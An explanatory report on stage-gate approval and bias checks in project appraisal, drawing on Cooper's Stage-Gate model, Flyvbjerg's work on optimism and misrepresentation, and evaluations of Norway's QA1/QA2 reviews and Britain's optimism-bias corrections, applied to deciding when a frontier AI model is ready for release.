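# Stage-gate approval with bias checks for frontier AI releases

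## Stage gates, biased proposals and model releases

A stage gate is a point in a project where work stops until named people decide whether it may continue. Manufacturers use gates to choose which new products to develop, and governments use them before committing money to railways, tunnels and other large public works. Some public bodies add a bias check, which requires someone other than the sponsor (the person or team that wants the project approved) to check whether the proposal is too optimistic or its figures have been skewed to win approval.

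Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, face a comparable decision whenever they release a new model. Releasing too early can expose many people to a fault that another month of testing would have caught, while releasing too late costs the developer revenue and keeps a useful tool from people who want it. Like an engineer proposing a bridge, the team arguing for release usually knows the model best and has the most to gain from approval.

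### How a gate works

The best-known version is Stage-Gate, a system for developing new products. Robert Cooper, who created it, describes five stages for a major project in *The Stage-Gate Model*: concept, business case, development, testing and launch. Each stage has a gate before it, to which the project team brings deliverables that the company specified in advance, such as test results and an updated plan. Senior managers, called gatekeepers, judge the project against criteria for whether it is ready and whether it is worth the money. They then choose go, kill, hold or recycle. A hold means the project passes but has to wait, and a recycle sends the team back to redo work that fell short. *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance* (Cooper and Edgett, 2012) lists a fifth outcome, the conditional go, which approves a project provided the team completes certain actions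 or specified events occur.

The term "Stage-Gate" first appeared in print in 1988, but Cooper traces gates to a first generation of processes, based on NASA's, in the 1960s. His own version grew out of an interview he did as a junior academic. In *The Evolution of StageGate*, he recalls a senior manager at General Electric's laboratories in Schenectady telling him that product development was "nothing more than a series of information gathering activities" meant to reduce uncertainty. Gates follow from that idea. Each stage gathers information, which the gatekeepers use to decide whether to fund more, so spending rises only as knowledge does.

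Cooper designed these gates to protect a company's investment. Stage-Gate International, which holds the American trademark, lists six criteria, including strategic fit, market attractiveness and financial reward against risk. None of them concerns harm to people outside the firm, so a release gate for an AI model could borrow the procedure but would need different criteria. The method also comes from the development of physical goods. Cooper says more than half of companies worldwide use it for those, but "not the IT products". Software teams typically work in cycles of about two weeks and could ship something at the end of each one. Some manufacturers now run similar short cycles within the stages and keep the gates between stages.

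Having formal gates doesn't ensure that anyone makes decisions at them. Cooper and Edgett surveyed 211 businesses and found that in about half of them, gate meetings produced no decision and served as project updates. Only 37% of respondents reported high-quality contributions from their gatekeepers. Written go/kill criteria existed at 85% of the best performers and a quarter of the worst. This is weak evidence for written criteria, because the best performers were only about 27 firms, selected on how respondents rated their own results, and Cooper and Edgett both led companies built around the stage-gate method. Their findings about failure are easier to believe because they had good reason to hope for better results. One respondent attributed missed sales targets to teams that wanted to "showcase their projects" and secure funding.

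### Optimism and misrepresentation

A proposal can be too optimistic for two reasons. Optimism bias is the unintended tendency to expect better results than similar efforts have had. Strategic misrepresentation, also called political bias, is deliberately skewing estimates to win approval. Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, calls the first self-deception and the second lying. Both understate costs and overstate benefits, so they look the same in a proposal.

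Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer who studies very large projects, debated the roles of optimism and deliberate misrepresentation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2003. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo had attributed failed ventures to optimism. Flyvbjerg (2003), in *Delusions of Success*, replied that they underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. He argued from the persistence of the errors. Rail projects in his database cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, and 70 years of data showed no improvement. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) argues that a profession that was merely optimistic would have noticed its errors and corrected them by now. Lovallo and Kahneman doubted that people, even experts, learn so reliably from their own mistakes and other people's.

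Cost overruns alone cannot show whether forecasters lied. When projects compete for money, the ones with the lowest cost estimates tend to win, so even honest, random errors would make the winners' estimates too low on average. Interviews provide better evidence of lying. Martin Wachs, who questioned American transit planners, met a young planner who had estimated that a proposed rail extension would carry two to three thousand passengers a day. An elected official told her to make it twelve to fifteen thousand, the number he thought a federal grant required, and when she refused, he asked her superior to take her off the project. Interviews like this show that the practice exists but are a poor guide to how common it is.

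After Kahneman met officials who plan infrastructure around New York, he and Flyvbjerg agreed that optimism and misrepresentation both matter. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2021) describes a scale of political and organisational pressure. Optimism explains most of the error when pressure is low, as in laboratory experiments, but misrepresentation probably dominates, with optimism adding to it, when a minister or chief executive must have the project. A flagship model launch seems to belong near the high end of the scale, since competitors are close behind and large sums depend on the date. This placement is extrapolated from railways and shouldn't be treated as a finding about AI companies.

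The remedy for a biased forecast depends on the cause of the bias. Honest optimists want a better forecast and will use one, but more data won't help planners who already have a better forecast and shaded the number anyway. "You will often as a planner know the real costs," one British planner told interviewers, but explained that politicians did not want to hear them. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* therefore recommends better methods where planners care about accuracy and changed incentives where they do not: independent review, publication of the forecasts and the reviews, professional or even criminal penalties for forecasters who repeatedly deceive, and private lenders who stand to lose their own money. *Managing Megaprojects* (Groom and Armendariz, 2021), a paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, makes the same distinction and recommends that people with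 no stake in the outcome do the appraisal.

### Reference class forecasting

The main tool against optimism is reference class forecasting, which estimates a project's outcome from the recorded outcomes of similar finished projects. Flyvbjerg gives three steps:

1. Identify a reference class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class, for instance how far final costs exceeded the estimates.
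3. Compare the new project with that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

The forecaster starts from the assumption, described in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017), that the project will do no better or worse than its predecessors. Anyone who wants to adjust the forecast does so from that baseline. The forecaster does not try to predict the particular events that will affect the project.

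Kahneman's own example is a team he belonged to that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that they needed between 18 and 30 months. Then somebody asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken. The expert answered that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that took less than seven years. He also thought their team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

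People usually tell that story to show how good the method is. The second forecast was far more accurate than the first, but it didn't change what the team did. Such forecasts can also affect decisions. According to Groom and Armendariz, the Dutch government did not build a proposed railway, the Zuiderzee Line, after a reference class forecast showed the likely overrun.

The method's weak point is that reviewers need trustworthy data on enough comparable projects. Flyvbjerg concedes that a reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technology. The method can also miss an outcome more extreme than any on record. Both limits are serious for frontier models. A sponsor who picks the reference class can also bias the forecast by choosing flattering comparisons.

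### The path of a model to release

An AI developer commits to a model at several points that are hard to separate, whereas a bridge project has one obvious moment of commitment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides development into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring after release, and notes that they often overlap. The table below regroups these stages around the decisions a developer makes.

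| Step | What happens | Where a gate could stand |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer trains a base model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips | Before the run begins, and at planned pauses during it |
| Intermediate versions | The developer alternates between further training and tests until a version meets its specifications | When the developer picks a version as a candidate for use |
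| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and systems start to use the model | Before first use, and before the model gains new powers such as write access to code |
| Limited access | Selected outside testers or customers try the model | Before the first outsider gets access |
| Public release | Anyone may use the model through an app or programming interface, or download it | Before launch |
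| Later updates | The developer retrains the model further or connects it to new tools and data | Before any update above a set size |

The gate before launch comes late. By then the developer has paid for the training and perhaps announced a release date. Flyvbjerg counts escalation of commitment, or justifying more investment by what one has already spent, among the ten biases that most often damage projects. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a release gate run by regulators, who could demand more tests, safeguards or training before they authorise a risky model. It also proposes that evaluators test models during training as well as after it.

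Internal deployment is the hardest step to gate. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Such systems often run with weaker safeguards than the public version. Researchers may use a "helpful-only" model, which complies with any request, and may let it change experimental code or launch training runs. Without customers who need stable versions, the developer can keep adjusting the system, so there is no natural point for review. A gate would need an artificial trigger, such as a new permission or a measured jump in ability. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal deployment "appears absent" for highly advanced systems.

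Many developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules that link a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it requires. Some of these frameworks contain the outline of a gate. One developer describes its process as "plan; evaluate and mitigate; and decide", with senior decision-makers involved throughout. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored that description at 25% because it left out which bodies take part. By Cooper's standard this is a serious omission, because people outside the meeting need to know who the gatekeepers are before they can ask them why they said yes.

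### What makes a release premature

After a bad release, it often seems obvious that the model came out too early. Flyvbjerg's list of ten biases also includes this one, hindsight bias, which is the tendency to see past events as having been predictable when they happened. A definition of premature deployment therefore has to be usable on the day of release, based only on what the developer knew or had undertaken to find out. A release is premature if the evidence required by the developer's own criteria does not yet exist, or if the evidence fails to meet those criteria.

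A developer that skips a required test has released prematurely, even if the release causes no harm. If the developer ran and passed every required test, a harmful failure that nobody had thought to test for does not make the release premature, though the developer probably needs better criteria.

Under this definition, a developer with lax criteria will almost never release a model prematurely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how unevenly companies apply their thresholds. Crossing one means "do not release" or "stop development" at some developers, and triggers a specified set of safeguards at others. Companies also often leave out a safety margin for tests that understate what a model can do. The same release might therefore be premature at one company and regular at another. The definition covers only whether a developer met its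 own criteria, so somebody else has to judge whether those criteria were appropriate. The criteria must also be the ones in force before the results came in, because otherwise a developer could pass any test by rewriting them.

Premature releases are harder to count than to define. Outsiders can fairly easily see rollbacks, in which a developer withdraws an update and returns to the previous version, but these only reflect problems that the developer noticed and chose to fix. A company that watches its models closely and quickly reverses bad updates will therefore look worse than one that leaves them in place. Rollback counts also miss problems in models that people have already downloaded, because the developer cannot recall those copies.

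Emergency restrictions, such as sudden limits on who may use a model or what it may do, have less clear causes. A developer might impose them because of a danger it had already found in its own tests, a new method of attack, a government order or a shortage of computing capacity. Only the first of these suggests that the model was released too early.

Overridden criteria, where a model fails a test it had to pass and someone approves it anyway, come closest to the definition. They are also the hardest to observe, especially for internal deployment. Ziosi and colleagues find that outsiders know far less about how developers make internal deployment decisions than about how they make public release decisions. A team can also easily keep the count of overrides at zero by calling a failed test inconclusive, or by writing a criterion so vague that no result could fail it.

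### What a delay is worth

Suppose that reviewers at a gate have to choose between releasing a model now and testing it for another month. Delay is worthwhile if

(present risk − risk after more testing) × loss > cost of delay.

In this invented example, a model has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident if the developer releases it today, and another month of testing and repair would reduce that to 5%. An accident would cost $500 million, and the delay would cost $10 million. Waiting avoids an expected loss of 0.05 × $500 million = $25 million, which is more than the cost of the delay, so the reviewers should wait.

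If the sponsor instead puts the present risk at 6% and changes nothing else, the expected saving falls to 0.01 × 500 = 5, and release becomes the better choice. The break-even point is 7%, so lowering the 10% estimate by slightly more than three percentage points is enough to change the decision, and nobody can measure that risk precisely. With the risk back at 10%, release is also the better choice if the sponsor values an accident at less than 200, puts the loss from delay above 25, or argues that more testing would only bring the risk down to 8.5%. A bias check that covered only the present risk would miss all three changes. Reviewers also can't tell from the 6% figure whether the sponsor believed it.

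The example also separates three questions that are easy to run together when asking whether bias checks work.

**Do they improve forecasts?** If the true risk is 10% and a reviewer moves the estimate from 6% to 6.8%, the forecast has improved.

The correction to 6.8% does not change the decision, because 6.8% is still below the break-even point. A correction to 10% should change it, but the gatekeepers may approve the release despite it, just as Kahneman's curriculum team kept writing after hearing from its expert.

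**Do they reduce harm?** They do only if the team uses the extra month to lower the risk. If the team just waits, the risk at release is still 10% and the developer has spent 10 without reducing it. The formula also leaves out any harm the model does inside the company in the meantime. Reviewers can also overcorrect. If the sponsor was right about the 6% and the reviewers insisted on 10%, they would spend 10 to avoid an expected loss of 5.

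Evidence is scarcer for each successive question on that list. A railway's cost forecast can be checked when the railway opens, but no single release can show whether a 10% risk estimate was right, so even the first question takes many comparable releases to settle. Answering the question about harm would require knowing what would have happened without the check, which is often difficult to surmise, as Groom and Armendariz remark about reforms to the governance of large projects.

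## Norway: outside review of large public projects

Since 2000, Norway has required outside consultants to review its largest public projects before Parliament pays for them. Enough of those projects have finished for researchers to compare their final costs with the reviewed budgets. Researchers have also studied what governments did after critical reviews.

The scheme followed a run of bad projects in the 1990s. The railway to Gardermoen airport and the new national hospital both finished late and well over budget, and a government working group found overruns in eight of the eleven large projects it examined. The Finance Ministry began with a check on cost estimates, and in 2005 it added a review, earlier in each project, of the choice of concept, meaning the kind of solution the state picks for a problem. According to the Concept programme's *Bakgrunn for ordningen*, a short history of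 the scheme, officials had come to see this choice as the state's most important decision as a project owner. Concept, a research group at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, has carried out or paid for much of the research on whether the scheme works. The Finance Ministry funds Concept, so it is largely paying for the evaluation of its own reform.

### Two reviews before two decisions

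The usual English names for the reviews are QA1 and QA2, for "quality assurance". The current rules, in Finansdepartementet's *Statens prosjektmodell* (2025), a Finance Ministry circular, cover state projects likely to cost more than NOK 1 billion, or NOK 300 million for digital projects. The threshold started at NOK 500 million (about €60 million) and rose to 750 million in 2011. The state's own petroleum investments are exempt, and hospitals follow separate rules. Other projects go through these steps:

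1. The ministry responsible for the sector orders a study of the problem, which must compare doing nothing with at least two different kinds of solution. For islands that need a link to the mainland, the options might be a bridge, an undersea tunnel or keeping the ferry.
2. In QA1, consultants check whether the study is consistent and considers the right options. They do their own cost-benefit analysis and rank the options.
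3. The Cabinet chooses a concept or stops the project. The ministry has six months after the review to bring the case forward or present a plan for more work, unless the minister drops it.
4. The agency in charge plans the chosen project in detail and logs any changes.
5. In QA2, which usually takes two to five months, consultants go through the cost estimate and the management plan, work out how uncertain the cost is and recommend a budget.
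6. Parliament votes on the project and sets its maximum cost.

The Finance Ministry, rather than the project's sponsor, selects the consultants by competition. It currently has agreements with seven groups of firms, according to the Concept programme's *The quality assurance scheme*. It orders each review jointly with the sector ministry, and consultants who have already worked on a project may not review it. The sector ministry still has some influence, because it decides when a study is ready for review. The consultants only give advice, which the Cabinet and Parliament may ignore.

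The agency and the consultants both attach probabilities to their cost estimates. A project has a 50% chance of costing no more than its P50 and an 85% chance of costing no more than its P85. Parliament normally sets the maximum at the P85, minus the value of a list of cuts that the agency could make if money ran short. The agency has to manage the project to the P50. If a road has a P50 of 1,000 million and a P85 of 1,100 million, the agency plans to spend 1,000 million and needs the ministry's consent to use any of the other 100 million, because an agency that controlled the whole reserve would be tempted to spend it.

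### Fewer overruns and larger budgets

The main test of QA2 is a before-and-after comparison of road projects. *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns* (Odeck, Welde and Volden, 2015) compares final costs with budgets for 18 large projects with estimates from before 2000 and 22 with later ones. Before the reform, projects cost on average 13.0% more than budgeted, and 72% went over budget. Afterwards they cost on average 10.8% less, and 27% went over. Chance alone would very rarely produce a difference that large.

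Odeck and colleagues also looked at smaller road projects to find out whether all road projects had improved at the same time. The last row below shows the original 40 projects, which are also included in the row above it.

| Estimated cost (NOK) | Mean overrun, estimates before 2000 | Mean overrun, estimates from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million | +10.9% (578 projects) | +11.4% (304 projects) |
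| 50–100 million | +6.6% (35) | +7.4% (31) |
| Over 100 million | +9.4% (47) | −3.8% (51) |
| Large enough for review | +13.0% (18) | −10.8% (22) |

Projects under 100 million, which were far too small for review, did not improve. The cause of the improvement therefore affected only the larger projects, but it may not have been the review. Odeck and colleagues note that projects between 100 million and the review threshold also seem to have improved. They attribute this to spillover, because the road authority estimates all its larger projects the same way.

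Estimates were on average 13% too low before the reform and 11% too high after it. Odeck and colleagues conclude that accuracy did not improve and that the authority had begun to inflate its estimates to avoid overruns. For the reviewed projects, the consultants' estimates were only 3% too high on average, against 11% for the authority, although a gap of that size could appear by chance about seven times in a hundred. The authority had a motive to inflate its estimates, since an overrun causes a scandal and a surplus doesn't. Padding also ties up money that could pay for other roads.

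The evidence for padding is weaker than it looks, however, because the study measures overruns against the P85, which should exceed the final cost of most projects even without padding. Some average surplus is therefore normal. About three of the 22 projects would be expected to exceed their P85, and six did. That may have been chance, since six or more overruns would happen about one time in ten if the P85 figures were sound, but padding alone would make so many overruns less likely. Individual errors ranged from 47% under budget to almost 20% over, so the authority may also have underestimated how uncertain its estimates were.

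Odeck and colleagues treat the older estimates as P85 figures too, without showing that they contained the same reserve, and some probably did not. Klakegg (2025), in *State of Norwegian Projects*, dates the road authority's regular use of probability-based estimates to the mid-1990s, but Odeck and colleagues' data begin in 1993. If the older figures were closer to P50s, part of the improvement comes from comparing the newer projects' costs with estimates that included a larger reserve.

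Klakegg's results for 94 later projects give a rough idea of how much of the fall in overruns the reserve could explain. On average, these projects ended 4.4% above their P50 and 4.8% below their budget, so the reserve was worth about nine percentage points. The mean overrun on large road projects fell by almost 24 points, so even if none of the older estimates had any reserve, about 15 points would still need another explanation.

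### Other explanations for the improvement

The strongest competing explanation is that the government was reorganising the road authority. Odeck (2014), in *Do reforms reduce the magnitudes of cost overruns in road projects?*, analysed 1,045 projects spread evenly over three forms of organisation. The authority started as a monopoly, but by the last period a separate, privatised company had taken over its construction work and had to compete for contracts. Overruns and delays on larger projects fell sharply in that period. Odeck linked this improvement to competition a year before he and his colleagues credited outside review with a similar one.

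Both explanations fit the table. The authority put its larger projects out to tender but not its small ones, so competition would also have helped only the larger projects. The 2015 study does not separate the two effects. The average large project also grew by more than two thirds, and the Auditor General was pressing the road sector to reduce overruns. The study counted only finished projects, which may make the later group's overruns look smaller than they were if projects that run late also tend to run over budget.

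Later studies cover more projects but do not settle the cause. *Construction cost performance under quality-gated framework* (2021) examined 110 road projects and found that costs deviated less after the scheme began, with a few exceptions. Welde and Klakegg (2022), in *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance*, found that about 25% of 96 government projects went over budget. That is a good record for large public projects, but higher than the 15% expected with a P85 budget. Some of the excess arises because the list of possible cuts puts the budget slightly below the P85. In Klakegg's figures, 59% of projects also exceeded the P50, compared with an expected 50%. Across all sectors, reviewed estimates still seem slightly optimistic, and padding does not seem widespread.

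Sweden has no equivalent outside review. Its transport agency does most of the checking itself, and no ministry acts as gatekeeper. *Governance regimes for large transport infrastructure investment projects*, which compares the two countries, concludes that Norway avoids overruns partly by setting larger budgets. Larger budgets are still useful because Parliament votes on a figure closer to what it will eventually pay. Britain pursues the same aim by requiring planners to add a correction for optimism.

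All these overrun figures exclude cost growth before Parliament's vote. On a railway upgrade through the town of Moss, the estimate doubled between QA1 and QA2. Even if the final cost had matched the QA2 budget, the Cabinet would have chosen the concept based on half the real price. Hanssen (2025), a Finance Ministry official, acknowledges in the presentation *The Norwegian state project model* that rising costs in early planning have been a problem. Since 2017, projects have had a P50 target from the concept stage, and large changes have to go back to the Cabinet.

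### How often a review stopped a project

QA1 more closely resembles a decision about releasing an AI model, because the Cabinet can still choose to do nothing. In *Statlige KS-prosjekter som har stoppet opp*, Jordal, Samset and Whist (2018) traced all 104 projects that had been through QA1 by September 2018.

| Status after QA1 | Projects |
|---|---|
| Continued with a chosen concept | 45 |
| Still in planning, with no final choice | 17 |
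| On hold | 16 |
| Sent back for further study | 12 |
| Continued in an improved form | 6 |
| Rejected | 5 |
| Withdrawn by the proposer | 2 |
| Approved and later stopped | 1 |

Only seven projects, or about 7%, ended in rejection or withdrawal, and Jordal and colleagues expected about 80% of all the projects to go ahead eventually. The promoters of Winter Olympics in Tromsø and Oslo withdrew after reviewers found that the Games would cost far more than planned. The review also improved some projects without stopping them. For example, the National Archives had proposed a large central building, but the government chose to expand existing archives and build a smaller digitisation centre.

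In Hanssen's newer figures, 57 of 128 projects that had been through QA1 went on to detailed planning and 71 were "rejected or put on hold". At QA2, 29 of 237 were rejected or put on hold. The QA1 count does not separate rejected projects from those merely waiting, so the 71 should not all be read as rejections. For an AI model, a hold could be what reviewers want, if the developer uses the time to run missing tests. In Norway, though, projects on hold are often waiting for money or for a place in the National Transport Plan, so the number of holds is weak evidence of how often reviewers persuaded anyone.

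It is also hard to show that reviews caused the rejections. Jordal and colleagues found critical reviews behind many of the stalled projects and concluded that the scheme brings considerable improvements. But Ydersbond, Tveit and colleagues (2023), in *Topp-politikeres bruk av beslutningsgrunnlaget for store statlige investeringer*, point out that Jordal and colleagues examined the reviews only of projects that had run into trouble. If the projects that went ahead had equally critical reviews, the criticism cannot explain why the others stopped.

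The counts could also understate the scheme's effect. A ministry that drops a project after its own study doesn't have to send it to QA1, and officials may never propose a weak project if they expect outside reviewers to find its flaws. Nobody has measured how many projects are dropped early or never proposed for these reasons, or how many of the rejected ones would have failed without a review.

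Ydersbond and colleagues interviewed 20 current and former senior politicians. Nearly all valued the reviews, and they thought the scheme had helped to weed out some very unprofitable projects. But they could name few examples, especially in transport, where several could not remember any project that had stopped after QA2. They knew of more cases in other sectors, including a police modernisation programme that the government broke up after a critical QA2.

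A negative review often just meant more work for a minister who wanted the project anyway. One politician said, "The political calculation decides." Several said that politicians had in effect made the decision before QA1, sometimes after promising the project in the media, so the review came too late to affect the choice.

The Stad ship tunnel shows how long a project can continue despite bad reviews. It went through 12 economic analyses over about three decades, and several were negative. One government shelved it in 1996, and another revived it in 1998. In 2018, the QA2 review found that it would cost far more and bring far less benefit than people had assumed. It was still in the National Transport Plan that September, although the government had not decided whether or when to fund it.

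The comparison with Sweden also concludes that neither country's system is likely to stop a poor project that a political majority wants. It cites a study of road investments in which neither costs nor benefits seemed to influence which projects Norwegian politicians selected, even though outside consultants can calculate whether a road is a bad investment. Costs and benefits had more influence in Sweden, which has no outside review.

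There is even less evidence on whether QA1 leads to projects that serve the public better. In one evaluation, 20 finished Norwegian projects scored well on keeping to time and budget and lowest on benefits relative to cost. In 2018, 13 years after the Finance Ministry introduced QA1, none of the projects in Jordal and colleagues' count had been operating long enough to evaluate.

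## Britain: compulsory corrections for optimism

Norway pays outsiders to examine each large project, while Britain starts from the record of other projects. Since 2003, anyone who asks central government to fund a large project has had to assume that its estimated cost is too low and add a percentage based on what happened to similar projects in the past. The sponsor can reduce this addition by showing that particular risks are under control. The rule makes reference class forecasting compulsory, and the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, supplies default percentages for sponsors who lack good data.

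### How the correction works

The percentages come from the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald, whose *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002) compared the planned and actual results of 50 projects from the previous 20 years, each worth over £40 million. Projects that the state bought in the traditional way, without private finance, had capital costs 47% above the estimate on average. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* turned these results into a starting percentage for each type of project and a lower one to reach before the government signs the main contract.

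| Type of project | Starting addition to capital cost | Target by contract signing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings, such as offices and general hospitals | 24% | 2% |
| Non-standard buildings, such as specialist hospitals | 51% | 4% |
| Standard civil engineering, such as most new roads | 44% | 3% |
| Non-standard civil engineering, such as innovative railways | 66% | 6% |
| Equipment, software and "leading edge" projects | 200% | 10% |

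The guidance calls the starting figures "upper bounds", but they are roughly the average of past overruns, and many projects did worse. Some of the figures are also based on very few cases. Mott MacDonald's list has only three traditionally procured projects in standard civil engineering, all of them roads, and only one in equipment and development, a ship lift at the Faslane naval base. A frontier model would presumably count as equipment and development, the category with the largest correction.

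The guidance works through the example of a specialist hospital that the sponsor expects to cost £100 million. As a non-standard building it gets the full 51%, so the appraisal starts from £151 million. The sponsor can then reduce the addition:

addition = starting percentage × (1 − share of past causes now under control).

Mott MacDonald asked people who knew the old projects how much each cause contributed to the overrun. For this type of building, weak contractors accounted for 5% of the overrun, complex design for 3%, poor information about the project for 6%, the site for 1% and an inadequate business case for 23%. In the example, the sponsor has fully dealt with the first four causes and 40% of the fifth. This removes 5 + 3 + 6 + 1 + (0.4 × 23), or about 24%, of the 51% addition, leaving 0.76 × 51, or about 39%. The hospital's expected cost is now £139 million, plus £0.9 million for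 the precautions.

The 0.4 is a judgement, and the sponsor has a stake in it. If the sponsor persuaded everyone that the business case was completely sound, the addition would drop to 32% and the hospital's estimated cost would fall by £7 million, with no change to the building. The guidance therefore requires clear evidence, which someone independent should verify, before anyone reduces the addition. If the addition stays high, decision-makers should withhold approval or attach conditions, such as more research. A high figure may be acceptable in an early outline but not normally in the full business case.

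The rule is still in force. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's manual for appraising spending, tells officials to use their own organisation's past forecasting errors where they can, and otherwise the default percentages. The newer method also subtracts the cost of prevented risks in pounds. In HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a £100 million infrastructure project starts with a 66% addition. The sponsor spends £10 million to prevent a risk that would have cost £30 million, which reduces the total from £166 million to £146 million. The project team doesn't normally receive the £36 million left of the addition. The organisation uses that figure to judge what reserves it may need, much as Norwegian ministries hold back the reserve above an agency's target.

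A higher cost estimate changes a decision only if the project's margin is thin enough. Officials can check this with a switching value, the point at which a project stops being worth its cost, like the 7% break-even risk in the example of a delayed model release. In one of the Treasury's invented examples, a project needs an initial investment of £2 million and would stop being worthwhile if that rose to £2.58 million. It would barely be worthwhile after a 24% increase and no longer worthwhile after a 51% increase. The 2003 tables had no percentages for benefits because Mott MacDonald found too little data, so a project with exaggerated benefit forecasts could easily pass the cost correction.

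### Gateway reviews

The guidance lists Gateway reviews as one way to get independent verification. The Office of Government Commerce, then part of the Treasury, set up this separate system shortly before the 2003 rule. In each review, a small team from outside the project spends a few days reading documents and interviewing people. A project can have reviews at up to six points, from the first strategic assessment to a check on whether the finished project has brought the promised benefits. In the original version, the team rated the project red, amber or green.

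A red rating meant the project needed immediate action, but it did not suspend the project or its funding. The report went to the senior responsible owner, the official accountable for the project, who decided how to respond. Only someone with authority over the project or its funding, such as a minister, the department's investment committee or the Treasury, could stop it.

In Cooper's terms, a Gateway review helps prepare for a gate but isn't one itself. The first reader of a bad report probably wants the project to go ahead. Staff may speak more frankly to reviewers because the report goes to their own side, but the rating has no force unless the people who approve the money see it and take it seriously. An AI developer that copied the traffic-light ratings would need to decide in advance who must halt a release that is rated red.

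### Overruns before and after the rule

The main evidence on whether the correction works comes from *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021), which covers 39 large British transport projects that the government approved after 2003 and that were complete before 2019. They exceeded their budgets by 5% on average, compared with 38% in Mott MacDonald's sample of 50 earlier projects.

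The fall from 38% to 5% does not measure the rule's effect, because the two samples are too different. Thirty-five of Park's 39 projects were roads. About eight of the 50 projects on Mott MacDonald's list were roads, and the rest include prisons, hospitals, power stations, the British Library and the Thames Barrier. Park's statistical test also treats the 38% as an exact figure, although it is an average from a small and very mixed group.

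The two studies also apparently measured from different points. Mott MacDonald measured traditional projects from an early outline of the business case and could not always tell whether the estimate included a contingency. Park measured from when construction was approved, with design complete, and included the contingency. A later estimate should be more accurate under any rule. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020) found larger risks at earlier stages, with most of the difference in the extreme overruns.

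Privately financed projects provide a rough check on this. Mott MacDonald measured their overruns from the full business case, which is closer to Park's starting point, and found an average of only 1% before the rule. Park found 9% after it. This doesn't show that the rule made matters worse, because the comparison involves just 11 projects before and eight after, and the 1% counts only extra payments by the state, while contractors bore most of the risk. But only traditional projects improved greatly, with their average overrun falling from 47% to 4%, and their starting point moved most. Park's explanation is that private investors had little reason to bias their forecasts, which left little to correct.

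Park also compared the British projects with 68 American ones from the same period. The American planners used computer simulations of cost risk instead of reference class forecasting, and they budgeted at the P70, whereas the British budgeted at the P50.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 39 | 68 |
| Expected to finish within budget | 50% | 70% |
| Finished within budget | 62% | 53% |
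| Average overrun | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Median overrun | −4.8% | 0% |
| Standard deviation of overruns | 39.7 points | 27.2 points |
| Worst overrun | 176% | 127% |

This is better evidence than the comparison with Mott MacDonald. Both groups were transport projects, mostly roads, and any general progress in building methods should have helped both countries. The American budgets were supposed to be more generous, yet they were exceeded more often. The nine-point gap between 62% and 53% could easily be due to chance in samples of this size, so the case rests on how far the American projects fell short of their own 70% target. When Park raised the British budgets to the P70 level, the average British project finished 4.7% under budget. A difference that large from the American average would occur by chance about 3% of the time, or 9% for roads alone.

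However, Park has no American figures from before 2003 and relies instead on earlier research that found no significant difference between the two countries' projects. Without those figures, nobody can tell how much of the British lead is due to the rule, because British road builders may already have been better at estimating before it was introduced.

The comparison also leaves out cancelled and unfinished projects, as Park acknowledges. With a window of about 15 years between approval and completion, the slowest projects had the least chance of being counted. One project left out is High Speed 2, the railway under construction from London to Birmingham. According to a post on the LSE blog, its costs have far exceeded the upper bound that the government calculated after adjusting for optimism. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, has also found that over-optimism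 persists in government projects despite the Treasury's guidance on it.

Even among the projects that finished, costs varied widely, with one 58% under budget and another 176% over. The British results were more scattered than the American ones, which is unsurprising, because adding the same percentage to every project of a type moves the average but doesn't identify which project will go wrong. A treasury that pays for hundreds of roads can tolerate this because the overruns and underruns partly cancel out. The correction is much less useful to reviewers who have to decide on one project.

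A correction based on the median project can miss the risk of large overruns. In Oxford Global Projects' analysis of 5,303 IT projects, the median project finished exactly on budget, but the average overrun was 42%, even with the most extreme results at both ends excluded, and a fifth of the projects overran by more than 50%. A P50 correction, which uses the median overrun, would therefore add nothing to an IT budget. If harms from AI releases follow a similar pattern, with most releases uneventful and a few very bad, reviewers would need to correct for the bad tail of past outcomes rather than the median.

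Even if the rule reduced overruns, it may not have made any project cheaper. A building that costs £138 million is 38% over a £100 million budget but 4% under a £144 million one. As in Norway, a larger budget is still useful to whoever approves the project, but Park's sample contains only approved projects, so it cannot show how many weak ones the correction stopped.

### Does bias cause the overruns?

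The correction assumes that planners systematically underestimate. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked this assumption in a 2018 paper that called the research behind it "fake news". They attributed overruns to the complexity of large projects and to changes in what a project is supposed to include, and saw no evidence that delusion or deception was the cause. They also objected to measuring overruns from the budget at the decision to build, which gives larger figures than measuring from the contract.

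Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied in *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (2018) that the right starting point depends on the question. The contract price works for judging contractors, but it comes too late for judging whether politicians had good information when they chose to build. This seems right, and it applies to AI releases too, because a risk estimate that improves after launch doesn't help the people who approved the launch.

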